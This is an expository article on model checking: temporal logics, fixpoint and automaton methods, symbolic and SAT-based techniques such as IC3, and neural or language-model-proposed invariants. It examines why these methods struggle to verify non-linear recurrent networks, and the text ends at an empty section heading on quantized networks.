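# Model checking of finite-state and piecewise-affine machines, and why it fails for non-linear recurrent networks

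## State machines, recurrent networks and the question a verifier answers

Model checking is a method of proving, by exhaustive computation, that every possible behaviour of a machine has a stated property. The user supplies a mathematical description of the machine and an exact statement of the property, and a program called the verifier works out whether the property holds. Computer scientists developed the method for digital circuits and computer programs. *Introduction to model checking* (Clarke, Henzinger and Veith, 2018) reports that industry now uses it widely for hardware and software.

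Model checking is harder to apply to recurrent neural networks. Such a network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items in a vector of real numbers, called its hidden state. Aoshima and Usui, in *Model checking RNNs with modal µ-calculus*, a poster for the 2020 NDSS security symposium, imagine a network that moves a control rod in a nuclear power plant to keep the temperature nearly constant. Its developers would want a guarantee that whenever the temperature is at or above a threshold α, the position of the rod will at some point be at or below a threshold γ. An attacker who found a way to break this rule could damage the plant and harm people living nearby. Tests cannot provide the guarantee, because there are infinitely many temperature sequences and each test covers only one. Aoshima and Usui hold that existing model-checking algorithms cannot provide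 it either. Some definitions are needed to explain what those algorithms require of a machine, and therefore whether Aoshima and Usui are right.

### Transition systems

A transition system consists of a set of states, a relation that specifies which states can follow each state, and a label on each state that records the relevant facts about it. Pnueli used essentially this framework in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). He allowed infinitely many states and considered the framework general enough for programs, robots and even biological systems, provided they evolve in discrete steps. A finite-state machine is a transition system with finitely many states. In a continuous state machine, the state is a vector of real numbers.

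A pump controller might have four states: off, starting, running and fault. From off, it can stay off or go to starting; from starting, it can go to running or fault; from running, it can keep running or go to off; and from fault, it can only go to off. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each can follow the one before, such as off, starting, running, running and so on. So that a run can always continue, every state needs at least one successor, and Yordanov, Batt and Belta (2007) consider only systems of that kind in *Model Checking Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*. A system is deterministic if no state has more than one successor. The pump controller is not deterministic, because it can go from starting to either running or fault.

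The discussion below relies mainly on two operations on sets of states. Post(X) is the set of states reachable from X in one step, and Pre(X) is the set of states that can reach X in one step. Katoen's lecture course *Model Checking* (2019) defines both for a single state and then takes unions. For the pump, Post({starting}) = {running, fault} and Pre({off}) = {off, running, fault}. A state belongs to Pre(X) even if it can also step outside X, so Pre({fault}) = {starting} although a starting pump may go on to run instead. Applying Post repeatedly to the initial states yields every state the machine can reach. Applying Pre repeatedly to a set of bad states yields every state from which the machine can reach a bad one. This is easy with four states, but with a continuum of states a computer needs a finite way to represent the sets and calculate with them.

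### Properties of runs

Pnueli's paper reduced the correctness of programs to two main ideas: invariance, where something holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will occur later. Eventuality was the important one for programs meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems and reactor controllers. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, builds statements about runs from the labels, the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and four temporal operators.

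| Operator | Holds at a given step if | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | φ holds one step later | At the next step the pump is off or starting |
| φ until ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | The pump stays off until it is starting |
| always φ | φ holds now and at every later step | The pump never has a fault |
| eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later step | The pump will run |

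A machine satisfies a formula only if all its runs do, so one run that violates the formula, called a counterexample, is enough to refute it. From the state off, the pump satisfies only the "next" example. It can stay off for ever, which violates the "until" and "eventually" examples, and it can develop a fault, which violates the "always" example. The pump does not satisfy "it will never run" either, because some of its runs reach running. A machine can therefore fail both a formula and its negation, so when a verifier reports that a formula fails, it does not follow that the machine satisfies the negation.

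The operators nest. "Always eventually φ" means that φ holds infinitely often, and "eventually always φ" means that φ becomes true at some point and stays true. The control-rod requirement becomes "always (temperature ≥ α implies eventually rod position ≤ γ)". Aoshima and Usui write it in the modal µ-calculus, which is more general than LTL, but LTL is enough here.

Properties also differ in how a run can violate them. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the distinction precisely. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The pump never has a fault" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a fault can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The pump will run" is a liveness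 property, because however long the pump has been off, it might still start. Continuations include all sequences of states, even those the machine being checked cannot produce, so whether a property is a liveness property does not depend on the machine.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "φ until ψ" requires that ψ eventually hold (liveness) and that φ hold at every step before then (safety). One proves safety by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and liveness by finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever.

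The control-rod requirement has the form "any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another", which Alpern and Schneider class as liveness. This is a weak guarantee for a nuclear plant, because a controller can wait any length of time after the temperature rises before lowering the rod and still satisfy it. A finite log of the plant's operation could therefore never be enough to prove a violation. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten steps", turns the requirement into a safety property, because ten steps without the right rod position are enough to prove a violation. Pnueli treated such quantitative timing questions as a separate domain and set them aside.

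### Soundness, completeness and decidability

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always reported "unknown" would be sound.

When a verifier cannot compute the reachable states exactly, a useful compromise is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of them and possibly others. If this set contains no bad state, the machine is safe, so the method is sound. If it does contain a bad state, the machine may never reach that state, so the result is inconclusive and the method is incomplete.

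A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer on every instance after finitely many steps, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Decidability is a property of a whole class of instances, so the halting problem is undecidable even though many individual programs clearly halt. A decidable problem may still take longer than the age of the universe to solve on inputs of ordinary size. When a verification method fails on a recurrent network, it may have failed because no algorithm could have succeeded, because it needed more time, or because it could not carry out its basic operations.

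### A recurrent network as a state machine

A recurrent network is a pair of functions, f and g. At each step t the network takes an input xₜ, updates its hidden state and produces an output oₜ:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)
oₜ = g(hₜ, xₜ)

In the plain version, as Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, f forms weighted sums of the input and the previous state and then applies an activation function to each component. With fixed weight matrices Wₓ and Wₕ and a fixed vector b, the two cases that matter most here are:

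ReLU network: hₜ = ReLU(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
tanh network: hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b), where tanh(z) = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1)

The graph of ReLU is two straight pieces joined at zero, while the graph of tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. Many practical networks also use gates, and the best-known of these is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each step from its input and previous hidden state. The network multiplies its stored memory by this vector, component by component, so the update contains products of two varying quantities as well as weighted sums.

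Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that a recurrent network can be viewed as an infinite automaton whose transition function maps a hidden state and an input to the next hidden state. To get a transition system in the sense above, take the hidden vectors as states and let h′ follow h whenever h′ = f(h, x) for some admissible input x. The current state and input determine the next state, but the transition relation omits the input, so a state has as many successors as the admissible inputs can produce. This is the standard way branching enters a model, and Tripakis (2019), in the lecture slides *Transition systems*, describes it as a way to avoid modelling everything.

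The number of successors a state can have depends on the network's inputs. If the inputs come from a finite alphabet, such as a fixed vocabulary of words, a state has at most as many successors as there are possible inputs. If they are real numbers, a state can have a continuum of successors. For example, a network with a single unit and the update h′ = tanh(h + x), where x can be any number between −0.1 and 0.1, can move from h = 0 to any point between roughly −0.0997 and 0.0997.

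The control-rod requirement refers to the temperature, which is an input, and the rod position, which is an output that may depend directly on the current input. A label on h alone cannot record either. Taking the pair (hₜ, xₜ) as the state, with successors (f(hₜ, x), x) for every admissible x, fixes this. In a real plant the temperature responds to the rod, and a model that admits every temperature sequence ignores this. A proof for such a model still holds for the plant, because it covers every sequence the plant can produce, but a counterexample may rely on a sequence that the plant would never produce. Marzari and Marchesini make a similar objection to existing tools, arguing that these tools admit hidden states that no real history of an agent could bring about.

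Most current verifiers for recurrent networks check a narrower range of properties than LTL can express. Marzari and Marchesini describe the usual task as robustness. Given a horizon of T steps and a nominal input sequence, the verifier checks that a score computed from the final hidden state stays positive when each input varies by at most ε in every coordinate. In LTL, this is a single statement about step T, preceded by T "next" operators. Such a check does not cover the control-rod requirement, which has no last step.

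### The doubling machine

A very small example will serve for both kinds of activation function. The doubling machine has one number h between −1 and 1 as its state and no input. It exists in two versions:

h′ = clip(2h), where clip replaces anything below −1 by −1 and anything above 1 by 1
h′ = tanh(2h)

The clip and tanh networks each have one unit and a recurrent weight of 2. The clip version follows one of three affine rules: h′ = −1 for h below −0.5, h′ = 2h from −0.5 to 0.5, and h′ = 1 above that. The tanh curve has no straight segment. Started at 0.1, the clip version moves through 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 to 1 and stays there. The tanh version moves through about 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854 and approaches 0.9575, where tanh(2h) = h. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, although there are infinitely many states. Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2010), in *Formal Analysis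 of Piecewise Affine Systems through Formula-Guided Refinement*, note that all the input-free piecewise-affine systems they study also have infinitely many states and a deterministic transition relation.

Two properties of this machine will recur.

- "Once h is at least 0.5 it stays so", or in LTL: always (h ≥ 0.5 implies always h ≥ 0.5). This is a safety property.
- "h eventually reaches 0.5", or in LTL: eventually h ≥ 0.5. This is a liveness property.

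Both versions have the safety property from every starting point. If h ≥ 0.5, then clip(2h) = 1 and tanh(2h) is at least tanh(1), about 0.76. The liveness property holds from every positive start and no other, since zero stays at zero and negative values stay negative. The number of steps needed grows without limit as the start approaches zero, so no fixed number is enough for all positive starts. The clip version needs 9 steps from 0.001 and 19 from 0.000001. The most informative answer is the set of starting states from which the property holds, which Yordanov, Batt and Belta set out to compute.

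### The claim and its premises

Aoshima and Usui argue briefly that existing model-checking algorithms do not apply to recurrent networks. These algorithms, they write, support only finite-state machines or piecewise-affine continuous state machines, which apply one affine map x′ = Ax + b on each of finitely many polytopes (bounded sets with flat sides). A recurrent network is a continuous state machine and a complex non-linear function. Algorithms that divide a continuous state space into regions suit piecewise-affine machines but not non-linear ones "because of complex state representations". Automaton-based algorithms suit only finite-state machines, because a continuous machine has infinitely many branches between its states. (The poster has "not infeasible" where the argument requires "not feasible".) Aoshima and Usui then propose an algorithm that encloses the network's states in approximating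 sets.

The argument rests on at least five premises, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. A recurrent network is a continuous state machine.
2. Its update rule is not piecewise affine.
3. Region-based algorithms work on piecewise-affine machines.
4. They fail on non-linear machines because the regions become too complex to represent.
5. Automaton-based algorithms fail on continuous machines because of infinite branching.

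The first follows from the definitions, at least if the network computes with real numbers of unlimited precision. The other four need examination.

Whether the update rule is piecewise affine depends on the activation function, but the poster does not distinguish between activation functions at this point. The difference matters for verification. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits the range of values that a unit can take and treats each part separately. This represents ReLU exactly on each part, but only gives tanh a tighter pair of straight lines around it.

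The premise that region-based algorithms work on piecewise-affine machines is also only partly true. Yordanov, Batt and Belta showed that a computer can carry out every step of such an algorithm, but they warn that the refinement of regions does not terminate in general. The phrase "complex state representations" could mean a great many simple regions or a few with curved boundaries, and these two problems have different remedies. The doubling machine can show only the first, because on a line even tanh maps intervals to intervals.

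The doubling machine has infinitely many states but no infinite branching. A network that takes words from a fixed vocabulary also branches only finitely. If automaton-based algorithms fail on these machines too, infinite branching cannot be the reason.

The published algorithms cover only these machines, but that does not mean the approach cannot cover others. For the region-based method, the poster cites Belta, Yordanov and Aydin Gol (2017), *Formal Methods for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, which concentrates on linear and piecewise-affine systems but also offers general frameworks for abstracting and analysing broader classes of model.

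## How model checking decides properties of finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is a directed graph, so a question about its runs is a question about paths in the graph. Two classical methods answer such questions, and both are sound and complete. The fixpoint method computes sets of states by applying Pre repeatedly. The automaton method combines the machine and the property into a larger graph and searches it for a loop.

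A controller manages requests for a shared device and has three states: idle, waiting and granted. It starts in idle, where it can stay or move to waiting. In waiting, it can stay or move to granted, and from granted it returns to idle. The property to check is "every request is eventually granted", written in LTL as "always (waiting implies eventually granted)", which has the same form as the control-rod requirement.

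### Computing sets of states by repetition

To find every state that can reach a set P, start with X₀ = P and repeat

Xᵢ₊₁ = P ∪ Pre(Xᵢ)

until a round adds nothing. With P = {granted}, the first round adds waiting, the second adds idle and the third adds nothing, so every state of the controller can reach granted.

For a machine with n states, the procedure always stops within n rounds. Xᵢ contains exactly the states that can reach P in at most i steps, so the sets never shrink. Once a round leaves the set unchanged, every later round would repeat the same calculation, so the set already contains every state that can reach P. If P is empty, the first round adds nothing and the procedure stops. Otherwise, X₀ has at least one member and every round except the last adds at least one more, so at most n − 1 rounds can add states and the procedure stops by round n. The controller has three states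 and takes three rounds, which is exactly this bound.

The set at which the procedure stops is a fixpoint of the operation, meaning a set that the operation returns unchanged.

The property requires every run from waiting to reach granted, so it is not enough that every state can reach granted. To check the property, the algorithm replaces Pre(X) with the set of states whose successors all lie in X and starts again from {granted}. The first round adds no states, because waiting has itself as a successor and idle has no successor in the set. Some run from waiting therefore never reaches granted. A second computation, with the original Pre, shows that the machine can reach waiting from all three states, so the property fails in all of them.

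If we remove the loop at waiting, granted becomes that state's only successor. The first round adds waiting and the second adds nothing, because idle can still step to itself. The final set is {waiting, granted}. It contains every waiting state, so the property holds from every state. The controller can still stay idle for ever, but then it has no request to grant.

### The modal µ-calculus and CTL

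The equation X = P ∪ Pre(X) can have more than one solution. If every state has a successor, the set of all states is a solution, even when P is empty and no state can reach it. The procedure above finds the smallest solution, which is the set of states that can reach P. Other properties require a largest solution instead. For example, the states from which some run avoids P forever form the largest set X in which every state lies outside P and has a successor in X. The smallest such set is empty.

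The modal µ-calculus is a logic built on this distinction. Besides labels and the ordinary connectives, it has ◇φ, which holds in a state if some successor satisfies φ, and □φ, which holds if all successors do. The formula µX.φ denotes the least fixpoint, the smallest set X that equals the set of states satisfying φ, and νX.φ denotes the greatest fixpoint, the largest such set. Both exist as long as enlarging X never removes a state from the result, and the syntax guarantees this by allowing X only under an even number of negations. To compute either one on a finite machine, one repeatedly replaces X with the set of states satisfying φ until it stops changing. For µ, X starts empty and only grows, and for ν, it starts as the set of all states and only shrinks, so in both cases it changes at most n times.

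Computation tree logic (CTL) is a special case. It puts "on some run" (E) or "on every run" (A) in front of each temporal operator, and each such pair is a single fixpoint:

| CTL | Meaning | µ-calculus |
|---|---|---|
| EF P | Some run reaches P | µX.(P ∨ ◇X) |
| AF P | Every run reaches P | µX.(P ∨ □X) |
| EG P | Some run stays in P for ever | νX.(P ∧ ◇X) |
| AG P | Every run stays in P for ever | νX.(P ∧ □X) |

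In CTL, the controller's property is written AG(waiting → AF granted), and the two-stage computation above evaluates this formula from the inside out. With suitable bookkeeping, each operator takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, so checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to that number multiplied by the length of the formula.

Fixpoints that depend on one another take longer to compute. For example, "some run visits P infinitely often" is νX.µY.◇((P ∧ X) ∨ Y). The inner fixpoint refers to X, so the verifier has to recompute it whenever the outer one changes, which can take about n² rounds. With d levels of such nesting, the simple method can take about nᵈ rounds. CTL cannot express this property, but the µ-calculus can express it and everything expressible in CTL or LTL.

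### Searching for a loop

LTL describes single runs, and the usual method for checking it treats each run as a word, the infinite sequence of labels along that run. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi regards both programs and specifications as languages, which are sets of words. A machine satisfies a formula if every word it produces is in the formula's language, or equivalently, if no word it produces satisfies the negated formula.

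To test this, the verifier translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph with a start state, labels on its edges and some states marked as accepting. The automaton accepts an infinite word if some path from the start state is labelled with that word and visits accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words satisfying it. Verifiers negate the formula before translating it because this adds only one symbol, whereas complementing the automaton can make it exponentially larger. In *Automata*, Vardi and Wilke review similar translations for five logics, including CTL and the modal µ-calculus.

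For the controller, the negated property is "at some point the machine is waiting and from then on it never reaches granted". An automaton with two states can express this. It starts in q₀, where it can read any label and stay. On reading "waiting", it may instead move to q₁, the accepting state. There it can read "idle" or "waiting" and stay, but it has no edge for "granted", so a path that moves to q₁ cannot continue if the request is later granted.

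The verifier then forms the product, whose states are pairs of a machine state and an automaton state. In each step the automaton reads the label of the current machine state while the machine moves to a successor.

| Pair | Successors |
|---|---|
| (idle, q₀) | (idle, q₀), (waiting, q₀) |
| (waiting, q₀) | (waiting, q₀), (granted, q₀), (waiting, q₁), (granted, q₁) |
| (granted, q₀) | (idle, q₀) |
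| (waiting, q₁) | (waiting, q₁), (granted, q₁) |
| (granted, q₁) | None |
| (idle, q₁) | (idle, q₁), (waiting, q₁) |

The machine violates the property exactly if the product has a cycle that is reachable from the start pair and passes through an accepting pair. Such a cycle is enough because a run can repeat it for ever. It is also necessary because the product has finitely many pairs, so a path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit one of them twice. In the table, the start pair (idle, q₀) leads to (waiting, q₀), then to (waiting, q₁), which can step to itself. The counterexample is the run that starts in idle and then stays in waiting for ever.

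Without the loop at waiting, (waiting, q₀) leads only to (granted, q₀), which returns to the start, and (granted, q₁), which is a dead end. The product still contains an accepting cycle, at (idle, q₁), but no path from the start leads to it. The property therefore holds, which agrees with the result of the fixpoint method.

A depth-first search can find a reachable accepting cycle in time proportional to the size of the product. The automaton for a formula of length m may have exponentially many states in m, so the whole check takes |M| · 2^O(m) time, where |M| counts the machine's states and transitions. The formulas that engineers write are usually short, so in practice the difficulty comes from the size of the machine.

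### State explosion

A circuit with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, and components that run side by side multiply their states. Forty-two independent copies of the three-state controller have more than 10²⁰ combined states. An algorithm that is linear in the size of the graph is therefore exponential in the size of the circuit that describes it, which is known as the state explosion problem. LTL model checking of hardware is decidable and PSPACE-complete (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024, *Neural Model Checking*). In principle, a verifier needs only memory polynomial in the size of its input, but the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit, and the known algorithms can take exponential time.

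*Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) describes early methods as keeping a list or table that grew in proportion to the number of states. To handle as many states as its title mentions, the paper's method calculates with descriptions of sets of states instead of listing each state.

#### Binary decision diagrams

A set of n-bit states is a function from n bits to yes or no. A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents this function as a flowchart that tests the bits in a fixed order. Merging identical parts and omitting tests that don't affect the outcome can make the flowchart much smaller. For example, the set of all 67-bit states with an even number of ones has 2⁶⁶ members, about 7 × 10¹⁹, but its flowchart needs only 133 tests because it only has to keep track of whether the count so far is even or odd.

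The fixpoint method also works on these diagrams. Let T(s, s′) be the diagram for "s′ can follow s". A state s belongs to Pre(X) if T(s, s′) holds for some s′ in X, and algorithms can compute Pre(X) from the diagrams without visiting individual states. For a fixed order of the bits, each set has exactly one reduced diagram, so comparing two diagrams shows whether a round has changed anything. Burch, Clarke and colleagues gave the algorithm for formulas of a µ-calculus in the conference version, *Symbolic model checking* (1990), and derived procedures for CTL from it.

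The size of the diagrams, rather than the number of states, limits the method. The diagram for the set of states in which two n-bit registers are equal needs about 3n tests if it alternates between the registers' bits, but more than 2ⁿ if it tests all of one register first. For multiplication, the diagram for the middle bit of the product grows exponentially whatever order the bits are tested in. Giacobbe and colleagues recount that such problems with arithmetic circuits prompted a shift to satisfiability solvers.

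#### Bounded model checking

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula over yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Bounded model checking uses such a solver to look for violations of limited length. It makes k + 1 copies of the state variables, one for each moment, and submits the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

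Any solution is a run that starts in an initial state and reaches a bad state within k steps. To find liveness violations, we instead require that the last state equal an earlier one and that the desired event not occur in the loop between them. For the original controller, k = 2 is enough to find such a violation, the run idle, waiting, waiting.

If there is no solution, the machine has no violation of length k, but longer violations remain possible. Every finite machine has a completeness threshold, a bound beyond which checking more steps cannot reveal a violation if none has been found already, but Giacobbe and colleagues describe this threshold as often unrealistically large. Engineers therefore commonly accept a bounded result. The robustness checks on recurrent networks with a fixed horizon of T steps are limited in the same way.

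#### Induction and IC3

Unrolling is unnecessary if a property is inductive, meaning that it holds initially and every step preserves it. Two queries about a single step then prove it for runs of any length. Most true properties are not inductive on their own. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a circuit that adds three numbers a, b and c in two ways. Its first stage stores r₁ = a + b, r₂ = c, r₃ = a + c and r₄ = b, and its second stage stores d₁ = r₁ + r₂ and d₂ = r₃ + r₄. All registers start at zero. The property d₁ = d₂ always holds, but it is not inductive, because a state with d₁ = d₂ and r₁ + r₂ ≠ r₃ + r₄ satisfies the property but leads to a state that violates it. The circuit can never reach such a state, but the one-step query does not exclude it. Adding the condition r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄ excludes it, and the two conditions together are inductive.

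IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, looks for such additional conditions automatically. It maintains a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames, each contained in the next. F₀ is the set of initial states, and every later Fᵢ is an over-approximation of the states reachable within i steps. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Look for a bad state in the last frame, Fₖ.
2. If there is one, use the solver to look for a predecessor in Fₖ₋₁. If a predecessor exists, treat it in the same way one frame earlier. A chain that gets back to an initial state is a counterexample.
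3. If there is no predecessor, the state is unreachable within k steps. Find a simple condition, or lemma, that excludes it along with as many similar states as possible, and add the lemma to the frames up to that point.
4. When Fₖ contains no more bad states, add a new frame and carry forward every lemma that a further step preserves.
5. If two neighbouring frames are equal, stop. No step leads out of that set, and it contains every initial state and no bad one, so the property holds.

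IC3 must terminate on a finite machine because it builds a sequence of ever larger sets of states, which can grow only until there are no states left to add. It usually stops long before that, but how soon depends on the lemmas, which standard IC3 can express only as "or" statements about single bits. For the adding circuit with W-bit registers, Su and colleagues show that expressing the missing condition takes exponentially many such lemmas in W, although it can be written in one short line of arithmetic.

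### How far the solvers get

IC3 is now the main engine of many hardware verifiers. In *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight single-threaded implementations of IC3 on 840 problems from three competitions, with a one-hour limit per problem. Their own implementation solved 606 problems, the best of the others solved 533, and the reference implementation by the algorithm's inventor solved 486.

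The 2025 competition was a harder test because its organisers excluded safety problems that all entrants solved within ten seconds. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that rIC3 solved the most problems in the bit-level safety track, 274 of 330, and the verifier nuXmv solved the most in the liveness track, 220 of 264. For 86 of these 594 problems, no entrant found an answer. An answer counts only if a separate program validates the counterexample or proof that comes with it. This check is worthwhile because nine of the 992 proofs submitted in the bit-level tracks were wrong.

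### Proofs that a neural network or language model proposes

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and several recent systems use machine learning to find them. *Neural Model Checking* applies this to the Büchi product. Giacobbe and colleagues look for a ranking function instead of an accepting cycle. The function assigns an integer to each pair so that no step raises it and every step out of an accepting pair lowers it. On a finite machine the integer cannot keep falling forever, so no run visits accepting pairs infinitely often. The function is a neural network with hidden layers of eight and five units. They train it on random runs, convert it to integer arithmetic, and use a solver to search the whole product for a step that breaks either condition. If there is none, the property holds regardless of how the network was trained.

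With five hours per task, this method completed 180 of 194 liveness tasks on ten standard designs. A leading commercial tool completed 156, nuXmv 117 and the academic tool ABC 57. The method failed on all ten tasks for a VGA display controller, where training stalled before finding a valid function.

A ranking function must work on every pair, even those no run can reach. In the repaired controller's product, the unreachable pair (idle, q₁) is accepting and can step to itself. The rank would have to fall on that step, which is impossible, so no ranking function exists even though the property is true. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, December 2025) removes this limitation. Its network also defines an inductive invariant, here a set of pairs, and only steps inside this set must obey the ranking rule. For the repaired controller, the invariant can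 consist of the three pairs with q₀ and (granted, q₁), all with rank 0. The extension also lets the method prove safety properties.

Their 634 tasks include the earlier 194. The numbers completed within five hours were:

| Type of property | Tasks | 2025 neural method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
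| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

In total, the neural method completed 554 tasks, slightly more than nuXmv's 540. On the combined properties, it was at least 100 times faster than the best of the other tools on 43% of tasks. The new experiments also weaken the earlier comparison, because nuXmv and the 2024 neural method each completed 172 of the original 194 tasks when tested with a newer version of nuXmv and a different computer. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that the designs are of textbook level, so these figures may not carry over to industrial circuits.

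The systems of 2026 use language models, mainly to propose invariants that are hard to express in bit-level IC3. Su and colleagues tested CIll on 222 checks of three small processors. Three conventional engines together proved 146. CIll proved all 43 that remained for the first two processors, though one proof finished after the time limit and the multiplication and division checks among them used simplified arithmetic. It proved none of the 33 that remained for the third, SERV. SERV processes numbers one bit at a time, so a wrong invariant may take close to 100 steps to fail, and bounded model checking often didn't catch it.

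*Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) places a language model inside the IC3 loop. In one example, two copies of a controller should finish at the same moment. Ordinary IC3 learns a fact about one bit that is true after one step but false later, while the language model proposes that the two copies are always in the same state, which is close to the real reason they finish together. The system solved 10 of 14 problems within an hour, and rIC3 solved 5. Most of the problems were chosen because they are difficult for conventional IC3, so these results do not compare the two systems on typical hardware designs.

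The solver checks each proposed lemma before it enters the proof, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false result. The surrounding IC3 algorithm also helps find proofs. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026), a language model without the IC3 structure solved 23 of 29 problems and ran out of time on the other six.

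### What the algorithms need from the machine

The first requirement is a finite number of states. Both classical methods rely on it in their correctness arguments, because it limits how many times a set of states can grow and forces a run that violates an LTL property to revisit a state. A machine with infinitely many states can violate a property without ever revisiting a state. For example, the tanh doubling machine started at −0.1 moves towards −0.9575 forever and never reaches 0.5.

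The algorithms must also be able to get from states to their neighbours. A search that visits states one by one needs a finite list of successors for each. Symbolic methods need only a way to compute Pre or Post for a whole set, or at least a solver that can handle the formula for one step. They never list a state's successors, so a state can have any number of them, provided that the result is again a set the method can represent.

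The fixpoint method and IC3 also need a test for whether two sets are equal, which they use to detect when they have finished. Decision diagrams make this test trivial. Bounded model checking does not use the test, which leaves it without a criterion for when to stop.

Finally, the repetition has to end. A finite machine guarantees this because it has a limited number of states, but the clip version of the doubling machine shows that it is a separate requirement. To find the states that can reach 0.5 or more, a model checker starts with the interval from 0.5 to 1 and applies Pre repeatedly. The successive sets start at 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, and always extend to 1. A computer can calculate each set exactly and easily check that it differs from the previous one, but the process never ends.

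## Applying finite-state methods to a recurrent network: infinite branching, machine numbers and learned automata

Aoshima and Usui's last premise is that automaton-based algorithms fail on a recurrent network because a continuous machine has infinitely many branches between its states. Infinite branching does stop a search that visits states one by one, but such a search can also run forever on a network with finite branching. One can get a finite machine from a network either by using the fact that a computer stores each number in finitely many bits, or by learning a small automaton that behaves like the network and checking that instead.

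### Where the search stops

The automaton method explores pairs of a machine state and an automaton state, and it has to list the successors of each pair. In the one-unit network h′ = tanh(h + x), with x between −0.1 and 0.1, the successors of h = 0 fill an interval. An interval has uncountably many points, so a search starting at h = 0 cannot finish listing the successors in its first step.

A symbolic method can handle the infinite branching without listing every successor, because it stores a whole interval as two endpoints. Since tanh is increasing, Post of the interval [a, b] is [tanh(a − 0.1), tanh(b + 0.1)]. Starting from h = 0, the first interval extends about 0.0997 in each direction and the second about 0.197. Later intervals keep growing towards a limit of roughly 0.612 in each direction but never reach it, so the computation never reaches a fixpoint and does not end.

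If the inputs are symbols from a finite alphabet, which a network usually receives as vectors with a single 1 in them, as Bollig explains, the search can list the successors of every state. It may still never run out of new states. Consider a ReLU network with one unit that starts at 0 and reads zeros and ones:

h′ = ReLU(h/2 + x/2), with x = 0 or 1

Each step moves the binary digits of h one place to the right and puts the new input in front. The inputs 1, 1, 0 produce 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary. After t steps there are 2ᵗ possible states, one for each input sequence. If the input is always 1, the state moves through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on without repeating.

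With finite branching, trying all input sequences in order of length will eventually find a violation of a safety property if there is one, because every such violation shows up after finitely many steps. The search is slow, since an alphabet of five letters has 9,765,625 words of length ten, and each additional letter in the word multiplies that number by five. If there is no violation, the search never ends, and no algorithm can remove this limitation in general. Bollig proves that even for a finite alphabet, it is undecidable whether a recurrent ReLU network with a sigmoid output accepts any word. The automaton method therefore does fail, but infinite branching is not the underlying reason.

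### A network on a computer has finitely many states

A network that runs on a computer has finitely many states, because its hidden values occupy a fixed number of bits. In principle, both classical methods are therefore sound and complete for it.

Suppose the clip version of the doubling machine stores h in 16 bits, as a multiple of 2⁻¹⁵. With real numbers, the search for states that can reach 0.5 never ended, because the lower limit of the set halved in every round. The limit now reaches the smallest positive number the machine can store, about 0.00003, after 14 rounds. The fifteenth round adds nothing, so the search stops and correctly returns every positive number the machine can store.

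A network with 128 units of 16 bits each has 2,048 bits of state, and therefore 2²⁰⁴⁸ states, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. An LSTM of the same size also stores a memory value for each unit, which squares the number of states. Symbolic methods do not visit states one by one, so the number of states alone does not rule them out. However, they require compact descriptions of sets of states, which the network's arithmetic may not allow.

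Decision diagrams are unlikely to work well here. They already fail on multiplication in circuits, and an LSTM multiplies two varying numbers at every gate. A plain network multiplies only by fixed weights, which is easier, but it computes many sums from the same values. A diagram that reads these values from the lowest bit upwards has to keep track of the carry in every sum at once. With two possible carries in each of 128 sums, there can be 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸.

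### The complexity of quantized networks

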